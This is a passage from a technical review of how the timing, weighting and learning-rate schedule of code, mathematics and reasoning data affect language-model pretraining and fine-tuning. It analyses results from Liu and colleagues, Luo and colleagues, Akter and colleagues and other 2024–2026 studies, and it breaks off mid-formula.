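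The bound also doesn't predict that 80% code will do worse than 10% late in training. It limits the loss on general text, whereas the reversal appeared in the loss on Python. Even for general text, a small S(t) reduces the penalty for moving too far, because that term contains S(t)². The benefit of midtraining shrinks only in proportion to S(t), since δ can't be large. On these assumptions, late code should have a weak effect, good or bad. Extra code would be harmful only if it moved the parameters in a worse direction, and the derivation doesn't explain why it would.

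### Switching entirely to code or mathematics

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the late data a weight of 100%, which they call continued pretraining. They compared the standard code mix with pure code starting at 83 billion tokens, and the mathematics mix with pure mathematics starting at 105 billion. The SFT dataset for mathematics was GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. The table gives the loss on the SFT task, where lower is better.

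| Model and task | Web text only | Early mix | Later full switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, Python | 2.656 | 2.504 | 2.530 |
| 160M, Python | 2.314 | 2.134 | 2.219 |
| 70M, mathematics | 1.384 | 1.339 | 1.383 |
| 160M, mathematics | 1.163 | 1.114 | 1.159 |

The early mix performed best in every row. It also gave a lower C4 loss than the full switch to pure code in all four cases. In the 160-million-parameter model, the full switch raised the C4 loss after SFT on Python to 5.369, compared with 5.254 for the model that had seen no code. Liu and colleagues conclude that some general data should stay in the mix.

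The two methods differ in both start time and weight, so the comparison can't show which caused the result. A fair test of the weight would have started both at 83 billion tokens. In the mathematics comparison, 23 billion tokens of training remain after the first 105 billion, but the mathematics source contained only 12 billion. Unless the phase ended early, the model must have trained on that source almost twice, even though Liu and colleagues chose the start times to avoid repetition.

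The table also shows that a model two thirds of the way through training could still learn a good deal from pure code, even if it had lost some plasticity. The switch to code at 83 billion tokens achieved 83% of the early mix's improvement in the smaller model and 53% in the larger. For mathematics, which was introduced 22 billion tokens later, the corresponding figures were only 2% and 8%.

### How much the learning rate explains

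The next table estimates how strongly each mix could have influenced the model. The figures are calculated from the published schedule, not measured by Liu and colleagues. "Exposure" means the learning-rate-weighted exposure from the first section. The calculation assumes that the full switch kept the original schedule.

| Code mix | Learning rate when code enters, relative to peak | Code tokens (billions) | Exposure (billions, at full rate) |
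|---|---|---|---|
| 20% from 12.6 billion | 98% | 23.1 | 11.6 |
| 10% from 42 billion | 85% | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| 20% from 63 billion | 60% | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| 30% from 84 billion | 32% | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| 100% from 83 billion | 33% | 45.0 | 5.4 |
| 10% from 105 billion | 10% | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 20% from 105 billion | 10% | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 80% from 105 billion | 10% | 18.4 | 0.65 |

Along the compensation path, the number of code tokens rises by half and then stays almost level, so by token count the later models were more than fully compensated. Exposure stays almost constant over the first step and then falls by half. By this measure, the last model on the path received far too little code and would have needed about 60% code instead of 30% to match the first. At 105 billion tokens, the required weight would have been 370%, so no mix could have matched the first model's exposure.

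The path therefore combines two different comparisons. Between 42 and 63 billion tokens, exposure hardly changes and the model gets more code. Between 63 and 84 billion, the amount of code hardly changes but exposure halves, so learning-rate decay would produce a higher loss there. A clear rise in loss between 42 and 63 billion tokens would be much better evidence of a real decline in plasticity than the failure of the path as a whole.

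Accounting for weight decay, which favours late data by discounting old updates, makes little difference. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, the discount has a timescale of about 33,000 steps, or 55% of the run. Code's share of the final weighted average of updates is then 3.5%, 3.8% and 2.1% for the three models along the path, so the last model's share is still about 40% lower than the first's.

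The other results for code fit the exposure figures fairly well. Delaying the 20% mix from 12.6 to 105 billion tokens leaves a fifth of the code tokens but only 1.4% of the exposure, and the gain in the 160-million-parameter model fell to 5%. The full switch to code had nearly twice as many code tokens as the standard mix but less than half the exposure, and it did worse. Loss need not follow exposure exactly, because a model learns more from the first tokens of a new kind of data than from later ones. But exposure correctly predicts which model does better in both cases, while the token count predicts the wrong one for the full switch.

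### Why more code could hurt at the end

In the reversal at 105 billion tokens, the mix with 80% code gave a higher Python loss than the mix with 10%, despite eight times the exposure to code. Lack of exposure therefore can't explain the reversal, and something about the heavier mix must have been harmful. If small updates were the only problem, the heavier mix would have moved the model further towards code and done better.

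Lost plasticity is one possible explanation, but in its simple form it doesn't predict harm either, because a model that barely responds to new data should barely respond to a large amount of it. To cause harm, the model would have to respond in a damaging way, for example by losing features it learned from web text without enough training left to build good features for code. Liu and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2024), who found a "stability gap" in continued pretraining, in which performance drops when the model moves to a new domain and recovers later. A model that switches to 80% code at 105 billion tokens has about 11,000 steps left, at a tenth of the peak learning rate or less, and may finish before it has recovered. If so, a longer run or a higher learning rate might remove the lasting damage.

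Liu and colleagues' result has another possible explanation, because they measured the loss after SFT. The loss therefore depends both on what a model learned about code in pretraining and on how well it then learned from 300 steps of SFT on Python. They chose the SFT learning rate by a search on the model without specialised data, and that rate may have been less suitable for a model whose last pretraining steps were mostly on code. Comparing the Python loss of the 80% and 10% models just before SFT would show whether the heavier mix had failed to teach code or had only produced a worse starting point for SFT.

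Liu and colleagues also measured how similarly versions of the 70-million-parameter model represent the same inputs. Representations changed less during SFT in models with code in pretraining, especially in the last layer, but after SFT, models with and without that code had very similar representations. This gives little support to the idea that early web text locks a network into a different internal organisation, at least one that this measure can detect. However, this analysis compared models with and without code, whereas entrenchment would appear as a difference between models given code early and models given it late.

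The two benefits took different amounts of time to appear. Liu and colleagues took checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model during pretraining and applied SFT on Python to each. With 20% code, the advantage on Python appeared soon after code entered, but better retention of general text appeared only after about 20,000 steps. A developer who adds code very late might therefore see some improvement on code without gaining the protection against forgetting. The learning rate was close to its peak early in that run, so the same number of steps near the end would probably achieve less.

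### How far the result carries

The compensation test covers only code, which Liu and colleagues chose because it had shown the strongest effect of any domain. Data closer to web text may tolerate a late start better or may gain less from an early one. The timing tests measured the loss on Python and on general web text after SFT. They don't show whether the models wrote working programs, which models of this size would rarely do.

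The small size of the models is a more serious limit. The run gave the 160-million-parameter model 800 tokens per parameter and the 70-million-parameter model about 1,800, so both had little spare capacity for a new domain. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* found that a poor start harms small models most, which suggests that the penalty for late code may shrink as models grow. The timing test can't settle this because its two models differ in size by a factor of little more than two. Their results also conflicted in the earlier version of the test, where one did better with code starting at 12 billion tokens and the other at 42 billion.

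The experiment also didn't test giving late-code models extra tokens or raising their learning rate again during pretraining, both of which require more compute. The failure of 30% code at 84 billion tokens therefore doesn't show whether a developer could succeed by extending the run by 20 billion tokens and rewarming the learning rate. The result is more discouraging for a developer who can do neither. One reason for the result is that, under a cosine schedule, the last 23 billion tokens together have less influence than 1 billion at the peak learning rate.

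Liu and colleagues presented the paper on 8 July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, in the session *Oral 5A LLM Training & Inference Efficiency*. In their slides, they repeat that high weights do little harm early in training but hurt models later, and they list larger models and the best time to introduce each kind of data as open questions.

Other papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on this conclusion. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* supports early exposure. Models that saw data from a specialised domain in pretraining did better than models that saw it only in fine-tuning, and replaying general data did not remove the difference. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* suggests that for some tasks, a model may not need the data in pretraining if the later adaptation is done well. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* most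 directly challenges the idea of a fixed plasticity window. With a decaying learning rate, mixing in specialised data earlier worked better than a final phase of only specialised data, but with a constant rate it worked worse.

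## Late data, the learning rate and the end-of-training mix

Code added late in training helped Liu and colleagues' small models little, but many developers give their best data, such as curated text, mathematics or code, more weight in the last part of pretraining. This is called end-of-training upsampling. Two papers from 2024 studied it: *Does your data spark joy?*, by Blakeney and colleagues, and *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, which divides pretraining into two phases.

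*MiniLingua* (2025), the report on a small open model for European languages, describes a more recent recipe. Over the final 10% of pretraining, the learning rate fell linearly to zero and high-quality data made up 30% of the mix. The training loss dropped sharply, but this doesn't prove the model improved, because high-quality text is easier to predict and a falling learning rate lowers the loss anyway.

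*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) has a better test, with four runs scored on the same benchmarks. Two runs used a cosine schedule and two used warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which keeps the learning rate at its peak and lowers it only at the end. In each pair, one run had a larger share of curated data over the last 10% of training. The WSD run with the extra curated data scored best, at 38.10, while the cosine run with the extra data scored slightly below plain cosine. The report tentatively suggests that the learning rate under cosine is too low by then for the model to adapt to the new mix. In the schedules it shows, the rate when the curated data arrive is still at its peak under WSD but at 12% of the peak under cosine. This explanation resembles one already considered for Liu and colleagues, who also used a cosine schedule and weighted code heavily late in training.

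The Index SLM runs compare late upsampling only with no upsampling. The upsampled runs had more curated data in total, so the comparison can't show whether the same data would have helped more if it had come earlier.

### Sorting the same data from worst to best

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens of filtered web text in each run, changing only the order of the documents. A small classifier had scored each document by its resemblance to high-quality sources, such as popular answers on a forum for simple explanations. One run used a random order, one went from the lowest score to the highest, and one went from the highest to the lowest. The random order spreads the best documents over the whole run, so it shows how well the model does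 when it sees many of them early. They measured the loss on 100,000 top-scoring documents held out of training.

At a constant learning rate, training on data sorted from worst to best quality ended with a much lower loss than training in random order. When the data ran from best to worst, the loss drifted upwards as quality fell. Under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule with a final rate near zero, worst-to-best sorting lost most of its advantage. Under a cosine schedule, it ended with a higher loss than random order. Luo and colleagues then varied the length of the WSD decay from zero to 37% of training, and separately varied the final rate. Sorting helped less when the decay was longer or the final rate was lower.

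Their explanation relies on the trade-off described in the first section. Learning rate decay suppresses noise in the updates, but in a sorted run it also shrinks the steps just as the best data arrive. Another experiment supports this. Luo and colleagues split the data into three stages and sorted each stage separately, so some of the best documents came earlier. Under cosine decay, this did better than a full sort but worse than shuffling. At a constant learning rate, the full sort did best.

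### Milder decay and weight averaging

One remedy is to stop decaying the learning rate sooner. Bergsma and colleagues found in *Straight to Zero* that the best final rate for shuffled data is close to zero. Luo and colleagues found that sorted data does best with a final rate of about a third of the peak, and with that setting the sorted run did better than the best shuffled run.

The other remedy is to keep the rate constant and average the last few checkpoints. Let M₀ be a checkpoint near the end of training and g₁, …, g_N the changes in the parameters between the checkpoints that follow. If checkpoint i has weight w_i in the average and the weights sum to one, the averaged model is

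M₀ + Σ_j (w_j + w_{j+1} + … + w_N) · g_j

Averaging checkpoints gives less total weight to later changes in the model, because fewer of the checkpoints include them. It therefore damps the noise of the last steps much as learning-rate decay does, but the model still takes full-sized steps while it trains on the best data. With six equally weighted checkpoints, the last change counts for one sixth. Luo and colleagues also tried weights that imitate a decay schedule, under which the last change counts for only 5%. On sorted data, these weights did worse than equal ones.

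The next table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. The last column uses an exponential moving average of six checkpoints.

| Order of the data | Cosine | WSD | Constant rate, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 49.13 | 50.56 | 49.94 |
| Worst to best | 49.73 | 50.34 | 50.95 |

Averaging alone doesn't replace decay for shuffled data, and sorting alone doesn't help under WSD. Combining the two outperforms the best shuffled run, but only by 0.39 points. In the cosine column, sorting improved the benchmark score but worsened the validation loss, so whether sorting appears to help can depend on the measure.

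The gain was larger when the data varied more in quality. Luo and colleagues simulated midtraining with 29 billion tokens of less strictly filtered web text, followed by 5 billion tokens of the better text. The usual recipe, with shuffled data in both phases and learning-rate decay in the second, scored 47.49. Sorting the data within each phase, keeping the learning rate constant and averaging raised the score to 48.69. Sorting only the second phase gave no gain, so the order of the poorer text mattered too. The best combination added a mild decay and scored about 1.7 points above the usual recipe.

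A simple model shows why a decay phase can be too long for sorted data. The parameters have to travel a distance L, and each of M data points supplies a signal in one direction and random noise in another. Sorting makes the signals approach the target steadily. An average over the last n steps lags behind the newest signal by about nL/M, which adds about n²L²/M² to the loss. The noise adds about L²/n. The two contributions are equal when n is about M^(2/3), which gives a loss proportional to L²·M^(−2/3). A decay over a fixed tenth of the run behaves like an average with n = M/10, so its lag stays at about L/10 however large M is. The model assumes that the best data lie closest to the target, which is the assumption most favourable to sorting.

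Other teams have also combined sorted data with checkpoint averaging. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) tests a run on sorted data in which the learning rate decays to a third of its peak and the final six checkpoints are averaged. *Puro-2B* sorts its data, holds the learning rate constant in a late phase of training, and averages checkpoints.

Luo and colleagues compare placing their best documents late with including them early, but those documents differ from the rest only in degree, and the model trains on related web text from the first step. Adding code or mathematics for the first time late in training is a larger change.

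### Specialised data under a fixed budget

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* comes closer to that case. A model with 630 million parameters first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate, then on another 21 billion tokens. The second stage included a fixed amount of mathematics, so giving the mathematics more weight meant introducing it later.

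The table covers the runs in which mathematics made up 10% of the continuation, or 2.1 billion tokens. Exposure is weighted by learning rate, as in the first section, and calculated from the schedules. "Tenth" and "half" are fractions of the continuation.

| Mathematics in the mix | Learning rate | Exposure (billions, at full rate) | Final mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | Falls throughout | 1.07 | 1.620 |
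| 20% in the last half | Falls throughout | 0.56 | 1.611 |
| 100% in the last tenth | Falls throughout | 0.14 | 1.679 |
| 100% in the last tenth | Constant | 2.10 | 1.542 |
| 100% in the last tenth | Falls over the last tenth | 1.07 | 1.539 |
| 100% in the last tenth | Falls over the last 4% | 1.69 | 1.516 |

When the learning rate fell throughout, saving the mathematics for the end gave the worst result, which low exposure explains. But mixing it in over the last half did slightly better than mixing it in throughout, even though it gave only about half the exposure. The model trained on the mix throughout probably lost some of what it had learned from the earliest mathematics.

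Two of the runs had the same exposure of 1.07 billion tokens, but the one with mathematics only in the last tenth reached a loss of 1.539, against 1.620 for the one with mathematics throughout. Late placement was clearly better here, although it wasn't the only difference between the runs. The learning rate in the late-mathematics run stayed at its peak for the first nine tenths, so the model also took larger steps on web text.

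The lowest loss came from keeping the learning rate at its peak for the first 60% of the mathematics phase and then lowering it. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the best decay began well after the specialised data entered and covered the last 10% to 40% of the training from that point. Some of these runs used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. This was also true when Python code replaced the mathematics. Code added late at a high learning rate therefore does not seem to need special treatment, at least by this measure.

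The position of specialised data mattered less when there was more of it. With the learning rate falling throughout, the gap between the best and worst weights in the final stage was 0.068 when mathematics made up 10% of the continuation and 0.007 when it made up 48%.

The theory behind these results explains why the best position depends on the schedule. In its simplified model, training adds noise at every step to the features that only mathematics uses, and only later mathematics can remove that noise. If λ is the strength of such a feature, noise from time s contributes to the final loss in proportion to

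η(s)² · exp(−2λ R(s)), where R(s) = ∫ₛᵀ η(t) γ(t) dt

Here η is the learning rate and γ is the weight of mathematics, so R(s) is the exposure to mathematics still to come after time s. If the learning rate is constant, putting all the mathematics last makes R(s) as large as possible for every s, which removes the most noise. If the rate falls, late mathematics adds little to R(s), and moving some of it earlier can help. Under further assumptions, when the rate falls linearly, the best schedule starts with only general data, then mixes in specialised data at a weight that rises as the rate falls, and ends with only specialised data.

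The experiment compares positions only within the final tenth of training, because even the earliest mathematics in these runs arrived after 200 of 221 billion tokens. It therefore does not show that mathematics at the end is as good as mathematics from the start of pretraining. It also measures the loss only at the end of training, which favours late data.

One further result does bear on the plasticity window that Liu and colleagues proposed. The mixture-of-experts model received the same billion tokens of mathematics after 20, 30 or 40 billion tokens of web text, while the learning rate was still at its peak. With the best decay tested, the final mathematics losses were 1.656, 1.626 and 1.608. Later starts gave lower losses, probably because the model had trained on more general text by then. The model may also have lost some plasticity, but not enough to outweigh that benefit.

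Giving late data a high weight has drawbacks. With a constant learning rate, or one that began to decay when the mathematics data was added, the loss on web text usually rose as the loss on mathematics fell. In the mixture-of-experts model, a sudden switch to mathematics also disrupted how tokens were divided among the experts. Raising the weight gradually largely avoided this and gave a similar final loss.

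### Repetition and the stage after pretraining

The learning rate also matters when a late source is so small that its documents must be repeated. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that validation loss started to rise after fewer repetitions when decay began earlier, and that a constant rate allowed the most repetitions before the rise. It suggests that small steps let a model fit the details of repeated samples more closely. This gives a developer with little late data a second reason to delay the decay.

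The learning-rate schedule that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best one for a model that will then undergo supervised fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared schedules in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models whose learning rate stayed constant after warmup performed better once fine-tuned than those whose rate had decayed. If that holds generally, a developer who plans to fine-tune could leave out the decay and train on late data at the full rate. But they didn't test how well a model retains data that came late.

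### Where the final model retains its data best

Before training begins, a developer would like to know the best position for scarce data. To find it, Bergsma and colleagues measure a finished model's loss on each of its past training batches, as described in the first section. They call the plot of these losses a training re-evaluation curve. All batches come from the same mix, so differences in difficulty average out, and a dip in the curve marks the part of training that the final model retains best.

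Bergsma and colleagues tested whether the dip in the curve is also the best place for high-quality data. They trained several models, placing the same data in a different tenth of the run each time. Validation loss was lowest when the data was placed at the dip. The experiment held the amount and concentration of the data fixed and compared early and late positions directly, which a test against no upsampling does not do. The dip usually comes late in training, but it can come well before the end if the schedule lowers the learning rate in sudden steps.

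Measuring the curve requires a finished run, so Bergsma and colleagues predict it beforehand from the timescale over which AdamW averages its updates. Runs with different learning rates, weight decays or batch sizes had curves of the same shape whenever their timescales matched.

The averaging formula from the first section gives a feel for the prediction. Let s be the fraction of the run completed and τ the timescale as a fraction of the run. With linear decay to zero, the weight of an update in the final average is proportional to

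(1 − s) · exp(−(1 − s)² / 2τ)

which is largest at s = 1 − √τ. For a timescale of 0.3 the peak is 45% of the way through training, and for 0.105 it is at 68%. At a constant rate the weight simply grows until the last step. The real dip should come later than these peaks, because the formula overrates early updates. Still, the formula shows why no single position, such as the last 10%, can be right for every run. Bergsma and colleagues used their curves to improve a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens.

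### Whether different data help at different stages

Position could matter for another reason, if a model needs different kinds of data at different stages. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, tested a version of this idea. They scored each small group of examples by the squared length of its gradient, a measure of how strongly the group would change the model. A high score early in training tends to indicate something new to learn, whereas in a well-trained model it often indicates noise. Within each batch, group i with score s_i received the weight

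w_i = exp(τ s_i) / Σ_j exp(τ s_j)

where τ is now a setting that was +1 in the first stage and −1 in the second. The model therefore gave high-scoring groups more weight at first and less later.

When Thakkar and colleagues reversed the two stages, a multilingual model scored lower than with the intended order on all six results they report. On one test of inference between sentences, accuracy fell from 70.12 to 67.62. But the method's benefit was uneven. The reversed order still did better than no reweighting on two of the six results, and the intended order did worse than no reweighting on one.

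*ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to whole topics while training a model of 124 million parameters. Topics with above-average loss gained weight for the first 4,000 steps and lost weight after that. The model learned faster and ended with a lower loss on most test sets, but its results on language tasks were mixed. The paper compared this method with ordinary training and with the first stage alone, so it doesn't show what reversing the order would do.

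These methods reduce the weight of difficult data late in training because such data may be noise. Code added to a run for the first time is also difficult because it is new, so an automatic rule like this might suppress the data a developer is trying to add.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for changes in usefulness without altering the training at all. They used saved checkpoints from 18 versions of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their measure is how much closer an update Δ_t brings the parameters θ_t to their final values θ*:

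‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖² = 2 Δ_t · (θ* − θ_t) − ‖Δ_t‖²

An update scores well if it points towards the final parameters, and badly if it is large and points elsewhere. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Almost no examples pushed the model away from its final state in the first half of training, but 8% to 10% did near the end. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and computing contributed more later. This shift appeared across model sizes, but came later in smaller models.

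Nishida and colleagues see this as support for recipes that add more mathematics and code towards the end. The support is indirect, because they did not train any model with the data in a different order. The final parameters also depend on the data the model received, so a run with more science early on would have produced different ones. When they used much earlier checkpoints as the reference point, the ranking of examples changed markedly.

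A second analysis in the same paper identified the training examples that would most reduce the loss on text from a particular domain. When the target domain was science, science examples were most overrepresented among these early in training, and less so later. This result gives no reason to hold science text back until the end of training if the aim is a lower loss on science.

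## Reasoning data in pretraining against more fine-tuning later

Code and science text added late in pretraining are still ordinary documents, but worked solutions to problems often arrive later, in SFT, when the learning rate is a small fraction of its peak. A developer who left them out of pretraining might try to compensate by fine-tuning for longer. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, using much larger models than Liu and colleagues did, and found that it fell short. They conclude on their project page that "SFT cannot compensate for a weak foundation". Their results support this for the amount of fine-tuning they tried, which was small compared with the amount of worked solutions the other models had seen in pretraining.

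### Four pretrained models

Akter and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline saw only a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the mix, or about 200 billion tokens. These came from different sources:

- The diverse set holds 336 billion tokens, of which 56% are mathematics, 17% code and the rest science and general reasoning. Its answers vary in quality and average about 550 tokens.
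- The high-quality set holds 1.2 million examples with answers by strong teacher models, and 71% of it is mathematics. The answers average over 10,000 tokens, so the whole set comes to roughly 12 billion.
- The mixed set combines the other two.

Right after pretraining, the baseline averaged 52.7 on a range of benchmarks. The models trained with the diverse and mixed sets both averaged 64.1, and the model trained with the high-quality set averaged 55.0. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where the diverse set raised the score from 47.2 to 75.6. Scores on commonsense reasoning and reading hardly changed, so removing a fifth of the general text did no visible harm there.

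The high-quality set may have had a small effect because of repetition and a short context window rather than its content. At a weight of 20%, the model must have gone through the set about 17 times, and the model's context of 8,192 tokens was too short for an average answer. The model with the diverse set was trained on new text throughout.

### Doubling the fine-tuning

Each model then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning samples. To test whether the baseline could catch up, Akter and colleagues doubled its SFT data. They report that this raised its average from 26.6 to 34.0, compared with 37.3 for the weakest model with early reasoning data and 51.0 for the strongest.

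However, the 26.6 is not directly comparable with the other scores, which come from SFT on the high-quality set. The baseline scored 29.9 after SFT on that set. The 26.6 appears to be the baseline's average over several SFT sets, since Akter and colleagues elsewhere compare it with 35.9, the average over three SFT sets for the models with early reasoning data. Their project page gives the gain from doubling as 4.09 points, which matches a starting score of 29.9.

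The table uses the corrected baseline. Each average gives equal weight to the four subjects.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | SFT | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 42.8 | 35.8 | 10.5 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| None | Doubled | 48.1 | 40.7 | 14.6 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| High-quality set | Standard | 50.5 | 40.0 | 24.8 | 34.1 | 37.3 |
| Diverse set | Standard | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
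| Mixed set | Standard | 64.7 | 53.7 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Doubling the baseline's SFT data closed 55% of its gap to the weakest of the other models, but only 19% of its gap to the strongest. With doubled SFT data, the baseline slightly outscored the weakest model in science and came within 2.5 points of it in mathematics and instruction-following. Code, which was measured by a single benchmark, accounts for about three quarters of the remaining gap to that model.

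### Whether the test was matched

In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter and colleagues ask whether adding reasoning data earlier is better "when the token counts are controlled". They define the problem as dividing a fixed budget of reasoning data between pretraining and SFT. The catch-up test, however, doesn't hold that budget fixed.

Standard SFT uses 4.8 million samples, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per answer. This amounts to four passes through the high-quality set, which has only 1.2 million examples. Doubling SFT brings the baseline's total to 96 billion tokens. A model with early reasoning data received about 248 billion, with 200 billion in pretraining and 48 billion in SFT, so the baseline would have needed about five times the standard SFT to match that total.

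The gap in learning-rate-weighted exposure is far larger. The learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and was 5 × 10⁻⁶ in SFT, a sixtieth of that peak. The figures in the next table are based on the assumptions that the pretraining rate averaged about half its peak, as it would on a cosine or linear schedule, that the SFT rate was constant, and that the extra samples came from the same set.

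| Phase | Reasoning tokens (billions) | Distinct tokens (billions) | Exposure (billions, at full rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with the diverse set | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Standard SFT, high-quality set | 48 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Doubled SFT, high-quality set | 96 | 12 | 1.6 |

On this measure, doubling SFT added less than 1% of what early reasoning data had supplied, and matching that amount at the SFT rate would take 6 trillion tokens. Both phases used batches of about 5 or 6 million tokens, so batch size doesn't distort the comparison. But exposure clearly understates the effect of SFT. The baseline's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, rose from 34.6 after pretraining to 69.9 after standard SFT. Part of that rise may come from a change in test conditions, but an exposure of less than 1 billion tokens plainly had a large effect.

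Comparing the baseline with the weakest model that had reasoning data in pretraining is closer to a fair test, because both saw the same 12 billion distinct tokens of reasoning. The weakest model saw them about 17 times in pretraining and four times in SFT, while the baseline saw them about eight times in SFT alone. The stronger models also had 200 billion tokens of varied problems that the baseline never saw, so their lead reflects both the timing of the data and its greater amount and variety.

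The test shows that a developer can't make up for missing reasoning data simply by doubling a normal SFT phase. It didn't cover training on the same 200 billion tokens at a high learning rate after pretraining. In Pawlak's image networks, most of a seemingly permanent deficit disappeared when the learning rate returned to its initial value. Akter and colleagues used an SFT learning rate close to the low rate at which pretraining had ended.

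### More data of the wrong kind

More SFT data can also make a model worse at some tasks. Akter and colleagues took the model pretrained with the diverse set, fine-tuned it on the same kind of data, and then doubled the amount of fine-tuning data. Its mathematics score fell from 28.4 to 23.5, while science and code improved a little and the overall average barely changed, from 32.8 to 33.0.

Selecting better examples had a much larger effect. Akter and colleagues kept only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the diverse set. Fine-tuning on these raised the mathematics score to 61.0. This suggests that short answers had taught the model to write short solutions. However, both runs used the same number of samples, so the longer answers also supplied many more tokens.

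In mathematics and science, the choice of SFT data could matter more than early exposure to reasoning data. The three models with early reasoning data averaged 32.3 in mathematics and 28.4 in science after SFT on the diverse set. The baseline, which had no early reasoning data, scored 42.8 and 35.8 after SFT on the high-quality set.

The mixed set's advantage also depended on when the models were tested. After pretraining, the model trained on it scored no better than the one trained on the diverse set alone, but after SFT on the high-quality set, it led by 4.3 points. The high-quality examples probably made up only a few percent of its reasoning data in pretraining, yet they seem to have prepared it for later training on the same material. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect. Each comparison uses one pretraining run per mix, so some of the difference could be chance.

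### A mathematical model of the two stages

In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) analysed a case simple enough to solve. A one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinearity is given pairs of inputs and outputs and must infer the linear rule that connects them. In pretraining, the inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The directions with little variation represent neglected skills, and the final test requires both kinds of direction. SFT shows the model the intermediate steps towards the right rule.

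If SFT continues until its loss is as low as possible, the relevant part of the model becomes

V* = −η Ω Φ⁺ − Γ₀⁻¹ (I − ΦΦ⁺)

Here Γ₀ is close to the covariance of the pretraining inputs, Ω contains the correct rules, Φ contains the information the SFT examples provide about those rules, and η sets the size of the intermediate steps. Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ, and ΦΦ⁺ projects onto the directions that the SFT examples cover. SFT replaces the pretrained solution in those directions and leaves it unchanged in all others.

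This model doesn't support the claim that SFT can't compensate. If the SFT data lie only in the neglected directions, and there are enough examples with long enough prompts, the error in those directions almost vanishes. Javanmard and colleagues therefore recommend examples that the pretrained model finds hard, because these reveal where it is weak.

Adding SFT examples can increase the error when they also vary slightly in directions the model learned in pretraining. Once there are as many examples as dimensions, the formula no longer depends on the pretrained solution, and SFT has to relearn those directions from a weak signal. In simulations with 400 dimensions, the error first fell as examples were added, then rose to a peak at 400 examples and fell again. With strong interference, even a very large SFT set gave a higher error than the best small one. The result depends on training to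 convergence, and the peak is typical of regression with about as many examples as unknowns, so a language model may not behave the same way. But a GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million parameters also did worse on this regression task when it was given too much SFT data.

Javanmard and colleagues represent reinforcement learning by a loss on the final answer alone, without the sampling and rewards of the real method. After k reasoning steps, an initial error in some direction is multiplied k times by a factor ρ. The factor is small if pretraining covered that direction and large if it did not. The largest safe step size is then proportional to

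1 / (k² ρ^(2k−2))

With ρ = 2, the denominator is 144 for three reasoning steps and over a million for eight. Training on the final answer therefore works well for partly learned skills but becomes extremely slow or unstable for missing ones. In this model, SFT with worked steps is a better way to teach missing skills than rewarding correct answers.

### The gap after reinforcement learning

After standard SFT on the high-quality data, Akter and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the baseline and to the model with the mixed set. Across eight benchmarks, the baseline's average rose from 36.1 before reinforcement learning to 37.9 after it, while the other model's went from 56.9 to 56.7. The gap therefore narrowed slightly, from 20.8 points to 18.7. They describe it as still widening at this stage, but it is wider only than their figure of 9.3 points after SFT, which is an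 average that includes weaker SFT sets and weaker pretraining mixes.

The paper also reports an advantage of 39.3% on AIME, a competition for strong school students, but the scores averaged over the two years tested were 39.6 and 14.2, a still large lead of 25 points.

Reinforcement learning changed both averages by less than two points, so this phase is weak evidence about whether a longer one could help the baseline catch up. Its context length of 8,192 tokens may have limited models that had learned to write answers of over 10,000 tokens. The baseline's score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, fell from 52.1 to 41.1, but gains on six other benchmarks more than offset this.

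### Chess as a test of pretraining and reinforcement learning

Measuring how much reinforcement learning can make up for weak pretraining requires varying the amount of both. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

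Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

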